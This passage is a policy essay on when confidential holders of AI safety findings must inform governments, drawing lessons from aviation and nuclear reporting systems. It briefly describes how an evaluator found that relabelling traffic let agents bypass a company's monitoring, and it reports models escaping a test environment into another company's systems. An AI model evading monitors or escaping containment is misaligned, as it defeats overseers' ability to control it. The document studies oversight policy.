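# When confidential holders of AI safety information must tell the government

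## What an escalation rule decides

Some private organisations learn about dangers in AI systems after promising to keep the information confidential. AI companies let outside evaluators test unreleased models, show auditors their internal records, and trade warnings with competitors through an industry body. An escalation rule sets out when such an organisation must, may or must not tell a government what it knows. Aviation, nuclear power, banking and medicine have had such rules for decades, but in AI most are still proposals.

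Suppose an evaluator spends three weeks at an AI company under a confidentiality agreement. The company uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for much of its own research, and it runs software to catch them misbehaving. The evaluator discovers that an agent could evade this monitoring entirely. She tells the company's safety staff, who think she is exaggerating and change nothing. Must she now tell the government? If not, may she? If the agreement forbids it, does it still bind her when lives could be at stake?

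In March 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent a staff member to the AI company Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of its agent monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing one setting was enough to route an agent's activity around it. Another bug left subordinate agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed that one within 24 hours of METR finding it. So Anthropic acted on at least some of the serious findings, but METR's public report describes no formal process for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

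An evaluator also cannot count on being able to publish instead. Later in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, the terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. The evaluators published a detailed report, but the terms did not guarantee that they could include a grave finding.

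### The parties and the possible rules

In this story, METR is a custodian, meaning a body that receives safety information in confidence and is neither its source nor the regulator. The source is the person or company that gives the information, here Anthropic or OpenAI. The recipient is the government body that would get the information.

An escalation rule can be a duty, a permission or a prohibition. A duty requires the custodian to pass the information on once a stated condition holds. A permission lets the custodian choose, and a prohibition requires it to keep quiet whatever it finds. Under a duty, the source knows in advance what it is risking, and the custodian is spared an awkward decision about a company that it may want to work with again. A permission lets the custodian use its judgement but also exposes it to pressure. A prohibition gives the source the strongest promise of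 confidentiality, but the public must then rely on the source to act sensibly.

A confidentiality agreement forbids any disclosure it does not exempt, so a contract that does not mention governments will usually prohibit telling them. Evaluators' published policies offer little guidance on when to tell a government. METR (2026) describes a system with six levels of confidentiality, in which staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename ("playful-panda") even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, and staff may not use non-public information to comment on AI companies. This high-level description contains no rule for telling a government, though METR's individual contracts may. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes terms that do not let developers redact a result because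 it is unflattering. The terms mention governments only as one of the parties SecureBio may consult about which material is too dangerous to publish.

### Who holds the information

At the end of 2026, evaluators have a deeper view than any other custodians. METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), describe a pilot in which METR examined the risk of losing control of AI models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had technical access to the models, reviewed non-public information about their abilities and safeguards, and wrote a private report for each company and one public report covering all four.

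Auditors will soon join them, because six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Compulsory audits will come later, and only in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the earliest date there and notes that neither California nor New York requires audits.

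The Frontier Model Forum is a different kind of custodian because the companies that give it information also own it, much as American nuclear operators back INPO, the body that inspects their plants. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the members in its sharing scheme. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes their agreement, in place since March 2025, to tell one another about exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A member may use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments.

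### Why anyone uses a custodian

The argument for an intermediary is that sources will tell it things they would keep from a regulator, even though a regulator could in principle collect all of this itself. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and found that few systems succeed both at learning from incidents and at punishing those responsible. A company will stop voluntarily reporting its mistakes if the agency that receives the reports can fine it. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each aim. The standard model is NASA's aviation reporting system, in which pilots report to NASA rather than to the regulator.

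The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument about AI, saying that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge. The Forum is an interested party, since its members would face the penalties, and its brief presents the point as a principle, without figures. METR's pilot is better evidence. Charnock and colleagues report that the four companies' answers to METR's questionnaire included information missing from their public documents, and that METR could publish its report without their approval. Companies will evidently tell a custodian more than they tell the public, but the pilot cannot show what they would have told a regulator with the power to demand the same answers.

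Escalation is difficult because the custodian learned of the danger by promising discretion, and each time it goes to the government it gives the next source a reason to say less. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and it may differ between a pilot who dozed off and a company with a contract to protect.

### The parts of a rule

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, including who reports to whom, how close to actual harm an event must come to be reported, whether the law requires the report, who learns the reporter's name, and what happens afterwards. An escalation rule needs a somewhat different list because it has to specify when a promise of confidentiality no longer holds.

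- The trigger is the event or finding that brings the rule into play, such as the theft of a model or a company's failure to repair a known flaw.
- The standard of proof fixes how sure the custodian has to be, anywhere from reasonable suspicion to a confirmed result.
- Somebody has to make the decision, whether that is the evaluator who found the problem, the head of the organisation or a panel with outsiders on it.
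- The deadline may run in hours or days, and may start only after the source has had time to put things right.
- The recipient can be a regulator with power to punish, an emergency office, a prosecutor or a security agency.
- Identities may go along with the information, or the custodian may first remove whatever would show who reported or who was involved (de-identification).
- A use restriction limits what the recipient may do with the information, for instance by barring it from punishing the source on the strength of it.
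- Penalties may attach to a custodian that stays silent when it had a duty to speak, or to one that reports wrongly, and a rule may excuse honest mistakes.

Small changes to these parts can make a rule nearly useless for the case it seems to address. California came close to adopting such a rule for auditors. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves an earlier draft of the state's law on advanced AI, under which large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have had to send the state's Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of completing the audit. This was a true custodian's duty, but completing the audit triggered it, whether or not the auditor had found a danger. An auditor who found something alarming in the first week would have had no duty to tell the state until 30 days after completing the audit.

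The legislature dropped the provision before passing the bill. Illinois kept compulsory audits but requires the developer, rather than the auditor, to report the findings to the state. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer sends a redacted copy of the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

### Three duties that people confuse

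The developer's duty to report, the employee's right to blow the whistle, and the custodian's duty differ in who acts and what triggers them, though discussions of AI reporting often conflate them. The evaluator in the opening case shows how much they can differ.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Nearly all critical safety incidents, as the law defines them, involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially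 higher risk of catastrophe. A hole in the monitoring that no agent has yet used does not qualify. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law does not oblige a company to report a danger, however specific and substantial, that has not yet become an incident. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The hole might appear there, but the summary would give the developer's description of it and the developer's view of how much it matters.

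Employees may report more than the company must. Staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report such a danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, but they don't have to. According to CalMatters, a developer may not use a contract to stop them. The Institute for Law & AI points out that evaluation providers and contractors get no protection from retaliation, although AI companies often hire contractors for this kind of safety testing. A covered employee who reported the hole in the monitoring would therefore be protected, while the evaluator who found it would not. New York's corresponding law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

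An escalation rule creates a duty for the custodian, and that duty falls on the organisation. Neither the California statute nor the Illinois audit provision requires the outside evaluator or auditor to alert the state. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from any "member of the public", which would include an evaluator. But the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the rest. This reporting route also covers incidents and not dangers, and the law's ban on gagging contracts does not cover an evaluator's contract.

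The custodian may still be able to rely on the developer's duty to report. A rule could let the custodian keep its promise if the developer shows that it has filed its own report, and require the custodian to report only if the deadline passes without one. This seems sensible for incidents, because it would avoid duplicate reports and leave most confidences intact. It would not help with the hole in the monitoring, because the developer has no duty to report that by any deadline.

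### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that policy proposals tend to blur. Information sharing is the continuous exchange of findings among companies, researchers and governments, usually by choice and before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting starts when a particular event meets set criteria and the company reports it to an authority, generally because the law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it under time pressure, led mostly by the affected company's own teams. The Forum adds that an office able to receive reports may still lack the people to act on them, which matters when deciding where reports should go.

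An escalation rule turns information that a source shared into a report to the government. The Forum warns that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger reporting obligations. That incentive is real, but the Forum is warning about schemes that trigger such obligations "inadvertently", and it proposes careful scoping as the remedy. Reporting under a narrow rule that every source has read before sharing anything is hardly inadvertent. The rule may still make sources less candid, though less so than if the custodian had no rule and broke its word in an emergency.

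The Forum's scheme helps less with the evaluator's problem. It would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels so that minor reports don't bury the serious ones. That concern is fair for minor reports, but the scheme would also class a gap in the monitoring of a company's most capable agents as an early warning sign. Because reporting would be voluntary, the company that declined to fix the gap could also choose not to report it.

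## Aviation: crimes and accidents are sorted out at the door

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system also accepts confidential reports from air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who sees something unsafe in American aviation. It has received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA must hand over reports of crimes and accidents with the reporter's name attached, and it passes on urgent hazards without the name.

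### Why the reports go to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots and told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but nobody had a way to warn the pilots of other airlines.

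The FAA first tried to collect safety reports itself. Finlayson and Ims (1983) describe the attempt in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, a study for the American nuclear regulator, which was considering copying the aviation scheme. In 1975 the FAA promised reporters anonymity and limited immunity, except for crimes and accidents. Pilots didn't trust the promise because the agency receiving their reports also punished violations. An FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions had failed in the late 1960s for much the same reason. So the FAA arranged for NASA to receive and analyse the reports, and helped to pay for it.

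NASA is part of the government, although it cannot fine a pilot or suspend a licence, and Connell, in *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, calls her agency the "honest broker" of the data. When NASA sends a report to the Justice Department, one federal agency is informing another. NASA also does not depend on any one pilot, because thousands of other reports arrive each month even if that pilot never writes again. A private evaluator such as METR, by contrast, needs an AI company to let it back in next year, and a company with a grievance can refuse.

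NASA hired the research contractor Battelle to run most of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in its early years, so private staff have handled the reports, but they worked under NASA's authority. NASA also bars ASRS analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

### What NASA does with a report

The reporting form has an ID strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. Under the FAA's official circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA looks for information about crimes, accidents, and hazards that someone needs to hear about quickly.

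NASA does not screen for ordinary breaches of the flying rules. In Connell's figures for 1988 to early 1999, more than a third of the problems analysts recorded involved someone departing from a clearance, regulation or published procedure. Finlayson and Ims explain that pilots and controllers would be much less willing to report hazards if NASA told the FAA about violations. The FAA therefore agreed that NASA did not have to report them.

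NASA asks for the reporter's name so that an analyst can telephone to fill in gaps. The analyst then removes everything that might identify the reporter or anyone else in the story. NASA stamps the ID strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Finally, NASA destroys the original report, after which it can no longer identify the pilot.

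### One report, three exits

Suppose a cargo pilot is landing at a small airport at night with half the runway lights out. He lines up with the taxiway beside the runway, notices his mistake at 200 feet and climbs away. He has broken a rule but hurt nobody, and he writes to NASA about it the next morning.

His report describes a hazard that could kill the next pilot, so NASA handles it as a hazard report. It removes his name and promptly alerts the FAA and whoever can fix the lights, most likely the airport's manager. The alert has to identify the airport but not the pilot.

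Now suppose he notices too late, lands on the taxiway and tears off part of a wing against a parked truck. Because this is an accident, NASA sends the report, with his name on it, to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and to the FAA.

If the pilot damages nothing but reports that he chose a small, dark airport because he was carrying cocaine, NASA sends the report to the Justice Department and the FAA, again with his name.

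Most reports get none of this special handling. If the lights had been working and the pilot had simply been tired, NASA would categorise the report and perhaps add a version without names to its public database. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than a fifth of reports are added to the database. Alerts are much rarer. NASA has issued a little over 8,150 in fifty years, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures.

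An alert does not oblige anyone to act, because ASRS has no authority to correct a hazard itself. Even so, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, report that NASA issued 130 alerts in the first quarter of operation and received 108 responses, with action under way on 70. A 2023 alert concerned confusing signs and markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for somewhere they could taxi.

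### What the FAA gives up

Pilots get two protections from the FAA. The first is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action unless the information concerns accidents or crimes. Under the circular, the FAA also will not ask NASA for the reports or for anything that might reveal who was involved.

The second protection is for cases where the FAA finds out some other way. Suppose someone in the control tower saw the cargo pilot heading for the taxiway and told the FAA. The regulator can investigate and find that he broke the rules, since it isn't relying on anything he told NASA. But it treats his having filed a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude", and it will neither fine him nor suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

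- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that he lacks the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA has not found him in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- He can prove that he sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when he learned of it or should have.

The returned ID strip is the reporter's proof that he filed, since NASA no longer has any record of his name. The finding of a violation still stands and rules out another waiver for the next five years, though he can keep sending reports as often as he likes.

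The waiver covers fewer cases than the promise of confidentiality. If the pilot had deliberately used the taxiway to save time, he would lose the waiver, but NASA would still remove his name, and the FAA still could not use his report against him unless his conduct amounted to a crime. An AI rule could also treat penalties and confidentiality separately. A company that knowingly ignored a danger might deserve a fine, but that alone would not justify making its evaluator hand over everything it learned in confidence.

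### Why the exceptions cost so little trust

NASA tells reporters in advance that the promise of confidentiality in its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not cover accidents or crimes such as hijacking, bomb threats and drug running, and it asks them not to send such reports. It can therefore forward a report of drug running with the smuggler's name on it without breaching confidentiality. The FAA stated in 2021 that nobody had breached ASRS confidentiality under NASA's management, and Connell made the same claim after 23 years and 470,000 reports.

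Confidentiality has only two exceptions, crimes and accidents, and a pilot can usually recognise either before writing to anyone. The eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, defines an aircraft accident as an occurrence during a flight, from the time anyone boards until everyone has left, in which someone dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft receives substantial damage.

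Accidents are also hard to keep secret. The aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately, whatever the pilot tells NASA, so a forwarded report reveals little that the investigators would not have learned anyway. A smuggler has no comparable duty to turn himself in, so the exception does remove a protection for him, but few smugglers would have reported to NASA in any case. Finlayson and Ims note that reports about crimes or accidents "rarely" arrive.

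The exceptions for crimes and accidents serve mainly to let people know what not to send, so NASA seldom has to choose between keeping a report confidential and informing the authorities.

Pilots seem to have cared more about who read their reports than about the exceptions for crimes and accidents. The FAA's own programme of 1975, which pilots distrusted, had the same two exceptions as the NASA system that replaced it. NASA received an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. The comparison is rough, because the FAA's programme lasted less than a year and, according to AOPA, an association of private pilots, a senior FAA official was also fighting for stronger immunity around that time.

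Connell points out that the ten days for filing may run out before the FAA or the NTSB has decided whether an event was an incident or an accident. A pilot who is unsure whether damage to a wing counts as substantial risks sending the FAA a signed account of his own mistake if he reports, and losing the waiver if he waits. The usual advice, "When in doubt, fill it out," is probably right for most pilots, but it conflicts somewhat with NASA's request not to send accident reports.

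### A charity, the airlines and the European rule

Britain has a private custodian, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), which is a charity with its own trustees. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), pays for CHIRP's whole aviation programme but does not run it. According to CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024), the programme had the equivalent of 2.2 full-time staff, helped by volunteer experts. A small custodian outside the state can evidently be useful to a regulator.

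CHIRP's *What we do* says staff take a concern to the relevant agency only if the reporter consents, and only after removing identifying details. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP)* (2024) says CHIRP will treat all reports in "absolute confidence". It also tells people to report accidents elsewhere, and CHIRP warns that writing to CHIRP does not fulfil anyone's legal duty to report. In the year to March 2025, the charity accepted 477 aviation reports and raised 69 with regulators or companies, according to its *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025).

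The consent rule works because the reporter usually wants something done. Many people write to CHIRP after their employer has ignored them. An AI company that has just rejected an evaluator's warning doesn't want anything done, so if the evaluator needed its consent to go to the government, the company would refuse.

CHIRP also protects employees much more than it protects airlines. It sends the CAA anonymised intelligence about companies the regulator is reviewing, and CAA staff have followed up with targeted checks that led some companies to change their policies. The regulator learns which airline has a problem with tired crews but not which flight attendant complained. A similar scheme for AI would protect a worried employee's identity but not the company's.

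American airlines run confidential reporting schemes called Aviation Safety Action Programs. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators. Each is a partnership between the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union, so the regulator is involved from the start, and the exclusions are correspondingly blunt. Pilots call them the "Big 5": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The pilots' union, ALPA (2025), held a briefing on them at its safety forum. A pilot who has been drinking can therefore work out where he stands before he files.

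European law requires a harder judgement about fault. Article 16 of Regulation 376/2014 bars authorities from bringing proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they know of only from occurrence reports. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or what amounts to gross negligence, a serious disregard of an obvious risk. The article also does not affect national criminal law. Britain kept an amended version after leaving the EU.

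Wilful misconduct is reasonably clear to the person committing it, but gross negligence is judged by someone else in hindsight. The tired cargo pilot knows that he lined up with a taxiway, but he can't know whether an official will call his decision to fly that night gross negligence. The British text seems to account for this problem, because it allows the authorities to apply the protection without these exceptions.

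The European approach is reasonable, since few people would want to shield a pilot who knew he was unfit to fly and took off anyway. But reporters must predict how a stranger will judge them, and a rule for AI could easily have the same problem. If the rule made an exception for "reckless" development, for example, every company would have to guess whether its own conduct counted as reckless.

### What carries over to AI

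Aviation's exceptions to confidentiality for crimes and accidents would be fairly easy to copy. If an evaluator found evidence of a serious crime, few companies could complain that they had expected it to keep quiet. The nearest thing AI has to an accident is a critical safety incident, which developers must already report under state law. A custodian that reported one would therefore reveal little new, just as NASA does when it reports a crash.

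The evaluator whose company ignored her warning has also found a flaw that she thinks could let an agent escape the monitoring, though none has yet. To call the flaw dangerous, she has to predict whether an agent would try to escape, what it would do next and whether anyone would notice in time. None of the exceptions on aviation's list requires such a prediction. Wei and Heim distinguish flaws in a system from the events they may lead to, and they found that even the events had no agreed definition as of July 2025.

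Pilots and AI companies also differ in what they know when they share information. A pilot knows what happened before he decides whether to write to NASA, so he can keep an accident out of the system by not reporting it there. An AI company lets the evaluator in before either of them knows what she will find, so it cannot keep out the findings an exception would cover. An exception that has almost no effect on aviation reporting could therefore weigh heavily on a company deciding whether to open its systems, even if the wording were identical.

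The hazard exit looks like the best model for her finding. It covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, it is quick, and it protects the source by leaving out their name. But that protection is much weaker when only a few people could be the source.

Finlayson and Ims saw this problem in 1983, when they asked whether nuclear power could copy ASRS. Tens of thousands of flights crossed American airspace every day, with different pilots in different places, while the same people ran the country's 75 operating nuclear plants day after day. They concluded that anonymity would "certainly be more difficult to ensure", but still recommended a similar system, run by a body independent of both the regulator and the industry. There are far fewer developers of the most advanced AI models than there were nuclear plants, and METR's pilot covered four companies. If METR had warned the government that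 one of the four had a hole in its monitoring, an official guessing at random would have had a one-in-four chance of naming the right company, and any technical detail would have improved the odds.

A useful warning needs a lot of technical detail. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. The list includes the agent's tools and their versions, its permissions, its memory, its connections to other agents and the logs of what it did. Some of the experts worried that such reports could leak data. Anyone who knows the industry could probably identify the developer from a few of these items, and removing them all would leave the recipient with little to act on.

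Having more developers would not entirely solve this. The danger to the cargo pilot came from the airport's lights, so NASA can name the airport and still protect the pilot. But the evaluator found a danger inside the company that gave her access, and someone has to name that company to get the gap in its monitoring fixed. Finlayson and Ims also point out that the FAA acted mainly against individual pilots, whereas the nuclear regulator acted against the utility that ran the plant. As in the nuclear case, AI laws put their duties mainly on the company, so hiding the name of the engineer who wrote the faulty code would not protect her employer.

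De-identification can still help with flaws that several companies share. The labelling gap that METR found at Anthropic would work well as an anonymous alert. Every developer could check that its agents cannot avoid monitoring by changing a label, without knowing which company the alert came from. A custodian could also pool findings from several companies before telling the government, though an urgent flaw may not leave time for this. Neither method would let an official check whether the company where the flaw was first found had fixed its own system.

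For a flaw at a single company, an AI rule would have to rely on a promise not to use the information for punishment, without the anonymity that ASRS reporters also have. The company's position would be closer to that of pilots in 1975, when the regulator read their reports itself and asked them to trust its word, which most of them declined to do. A company might be more trusting if the promise were in a statute that its lawyers could enforce.

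## Nuclear power: the industry's own inspector and the regulator

American nuclear plants have two inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down or fine their owners. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that the owners founded and pay for, and it keeps its reports from the public. INPO can't hide which plant a report concerns, so it protects its members by limiting who reads its reports and what the NRC may do with them.

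The plant's owner has the legal duty to report a danger. INPO has agreed to release its most important findings, but nobody can enforce that agreement. Since 1990 the NRC has told its inspectors to read INPO's reports, mainly to check that the owner has reported what it should.

### An inspector without legal powers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that plants had to do more than satisfy the NRC's rules, and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities responded by setting up INPO, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

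In the late 1980s INPO's teams visited each plant about every 16 months. They compared its operations with INPO's standards, which are deliberately higher than the legal minimum, and reported their findings to the company's senior executives at an exit meeting. INPO then wrote a confidential report, the company replied in writing to each criticism, and the next team checked whether the company had done what it promised. INPO also gave each plant a rating, with 5 the worst.

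INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor. It relies mostly on pressure from the other members, who have reason to care about each other's safety. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) explains that INPO's founders assumed one accident could ruin every nuclear company. INPO's reports also went to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities sponsor, so the owner of a badly run plant had to worry about its insurance too.

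### The 1988 agreement, clause by clause

A memorandum of agreement between INPO and the NRC, which took effect on 20 October 1988, set out how they would share information. The NRC has a copy on file with D'Amato (1990), a letter in which a New York senator passed on a local group's complaint about INPO's secrecy.

The agreement is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it whenever it thinks its duties require this. It promises to warn INPO beforehand only if a warning is "appropriate and practical". A utility that opens its plant to INPO is therefore relying on a policy that the NRC can change. Pilots have a firmer promise, because theirs is in a federal regulation.

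The agreement does not cover fragments from unfinished work or anything that INPO or the NRC received in confidence. Excluding unfinished work is sensible, because a half-finished inspection raises many suspicions that turn out to be wrong. But the exclusion for confidential information could cover almost everything INPO hears, because people at the plants speak to its teams in confidence.

The next clause limits the exclusion. Whoever holds the information must take "appropriate and timely steps" to lift the restriction once the information has proved accurate and matters to a significant safety conclusion. This clause is the closest the agreement comes to an escalation rule, and it applies to both the NRC and INPO, to the extent that it is binding.

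Suppose an operator tells an INPO evaluator in confidence that a colleague sleeps through the night shift. INPO can keep this confidential while it is unconfirmed. The evaluator then returns at three in the morning and finds two operators asleep. This confirms the story and supports the conclusion that nobody is reliably watching the reactor, so INPO should allow the information to be released. But INPO decides for itself when it has confirmed something and whether it is important enough. The clause sets no specific deadline and no penalty for withholding a finding, and it does not require INPO to send the information to the NRC.

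The agreement partly fills that last gap by requiring each side to use its best efforts and "a reasonable degree of care" to get significant safety information to the other in good time. It requires no more than this because either side may not know how much the other already knows. That excuse is reasonable, but INPO could use it in nearly every case by saying it assumed the NRC's own inspectors had noticed the problem.

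According to an appendix on INPO's plant evaluations, INPO expects its members to let NRC staff read the reports, and NRC managers can also read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC may send someone to watch an evaluation if the plant's owner agrees, but normally not someone from the regional office that oversees the plant, whose staff are best placed to act on the findings.

The appendix also limits what the NRC does with INPO's findings. INPO has its own system for getting members to correct faults, so the NRC is to pursue the findings mainly where they may involve a significant safety problem and the NRC has "no other reasonable alternative" for meeting its legal responsibilities. If an INPO evaluation leads a utility to discover that it has broken a rule, the NRC treats the violation as one the utility found itself. These terms are an unenforceable use restriction that lets the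 NRC know about a problem but discourages it from enforcing INPO's findings.

The two organisations have revised the agreement several times. NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) keeps the clauses on confidential and confirmed information almost word for word. It includes only "best efforts", not reasonable care or good time, and drops the word "primarily" from the limit on pursuing INPO's findings. Both changes slightly weaken the commitment to act, but they may have made little practical difference because neither side could enforce the earlier wording.

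A revision in 2010 changed even less. Andersen (2010), in *Updated Memorandum of Agreement*, told the head of the NRC's staff that the revision reflected a new name for one of INPO's products. The current agreement dates from 1 December 2022, according to the NRC (2026). Miller (2023), summarising a meeting between the two organisations, describes how the NRC checks the industry's training under this agreement. The method is nearly identical to the one in the 2007 text.

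### The owner reports and the regulator checks

The agreement can be this lenient because the law places the duty to report on the company that holds the plant's licence. *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, prepared jointly by the NRC and INPO and published in May 2026, gives that company primary responsibility for the plant's safety. The company must report events such as shutdowns and departures from the plant's technical limits, as well as any significant violation or safety deficiency. If INPO discovers a serious fault, the company learns of it at the exit meeting and must then tell the NRC.

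When the NRC holds a hearing on a licence, the parties have a similar duty to tell the hearing board about new information that matters to a disputed issue. According to GAO, a plant owner should therefore disclose a relevant INPO finding. INPO is not a party and need not volunteer anything, although a party could subpoena it.

Relying on the owner is risky because the owner may not report. A 1990 dispute over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire exposed this problem. Citizens' groups had obtained INPO's reports on the plant, and the group that wrote to D'Amato said they revealed many problems that the NRC had not addressed in licensing Seabrook, some in crucial safety systems. That group was campaigning against another nuclear plant at the time, so its description needs some caution. But a congressional subcommittee was also worried that the NRC had not reviewed certain INPO reports before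 allowing Seabrook to run at full power.

The NRC replied that it did not need to review every INPO document, because owners already had to report any significant violation or deficiency that INPO identified. The NRC described the law fairly, but didn't explain how it would find out if an owner failed to report. Until then, it had largely let the inspectors stationed at each plant decide which INPO reports to read.

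In August 1990 the NRC changed its rules to require the inspectors at each plant to read every INPO evaluation promptly and record that they had done so. They also had to check whether INPO's results were broadly consistent with the NRC's, and whether the owner had reported every significant safety issue INPO had identified. They could not take the report away, copy it for colleagues or base regulatory action on it. If an issue in a report could substantially affect safety in the short term, the inspector could, with the regional administrator's agreement, ask the owner what it had done about it.

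This arrangement spares INPO the custodian's dilemma of whether to break a member's confidence, because every member knows in advance that an NRC inspector will read the report. If an owner hides a serious fault, the inspector may find it in INPO's report and ask why the owner said nothing. The NRC can then act on the fault or on the failure to report it, using evidence it gathers at the plant.

GAO found little sign that the NRC had ever used this access. NRC staff told the auditors that they would use INPO's evaluations in "rare instances" but could not name one. They said that INPO's findings were very general and that inspectors usually already knew about the serious problems.

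That result is hard to interpret. If owners were reporting everything they should, perhaps partly for fear of being caught, the inspectors would have had nothing to catch. The result would have been the same if inspectors had skimmed a vague report and signed a form to say they had read it. GAO finished its work in February 1991, only six months after the new rule, so what it heard was mostly about the years when reading was optional. The result does at least suggest that giving a regulator access to a custodian's reports achieves little if nobody has to read them.

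GAO did find one clear disadvantage for the public. The NRC publishes information notices to warn all plants of a problem discovered at one of them. Over two years, NRC staff decided about 12 times not to issue a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 180 notices in the same period, so it dropped roughly one in sixteen of the notices it considered.

In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about relief valves that three plants had set up wrongly. A bad setting could disable a safety system and make it harder to shut the plant down safely. INPO sent its members a report on the same valves first, and the NRC dropped its notice. The plants were warned, but people living near them did not learn that the NRC thought other plants might have the same fault. Residents could often read about the original events, because owners' reports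 to the NRC are public.

GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject. The 2007 agreement partly meets this recommendation. The NRC may take INPO's work into account, but it cannot decide against a public warning solely because INPO has dealt with the issue.

The NRC had cut back its inspections for a similar reason. In 1981 it sent special teams to examine the management of ten plants. From 1982 it examined only three to six a year, because INPO had begun similar evaluations that NRC staff considered more thorough. GAO found no evidence by 1991 that the NRC was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections, and the NRC had replaced the special teams for other reasons. Even so, a good private inspector tempts the government to inspect less itself, and if it does, it depends more on reports that it has agreed not to use.

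A government could apply the nuclear arrangement to AI by requiring developers to report serious dangers and letting an official visit the developer to read the outside evaluator's report. The evaluator would not have to break a promise, because the developer would have accepted the official's visit from the start. But the reporting duty would have to be broader than California's, which covers incidents but not a flaw in a developer's monitoring that no one has exploited. AI companies also have no equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors, who know a plant well enough to notice when a report doesn't match it.

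### Peach Bottom

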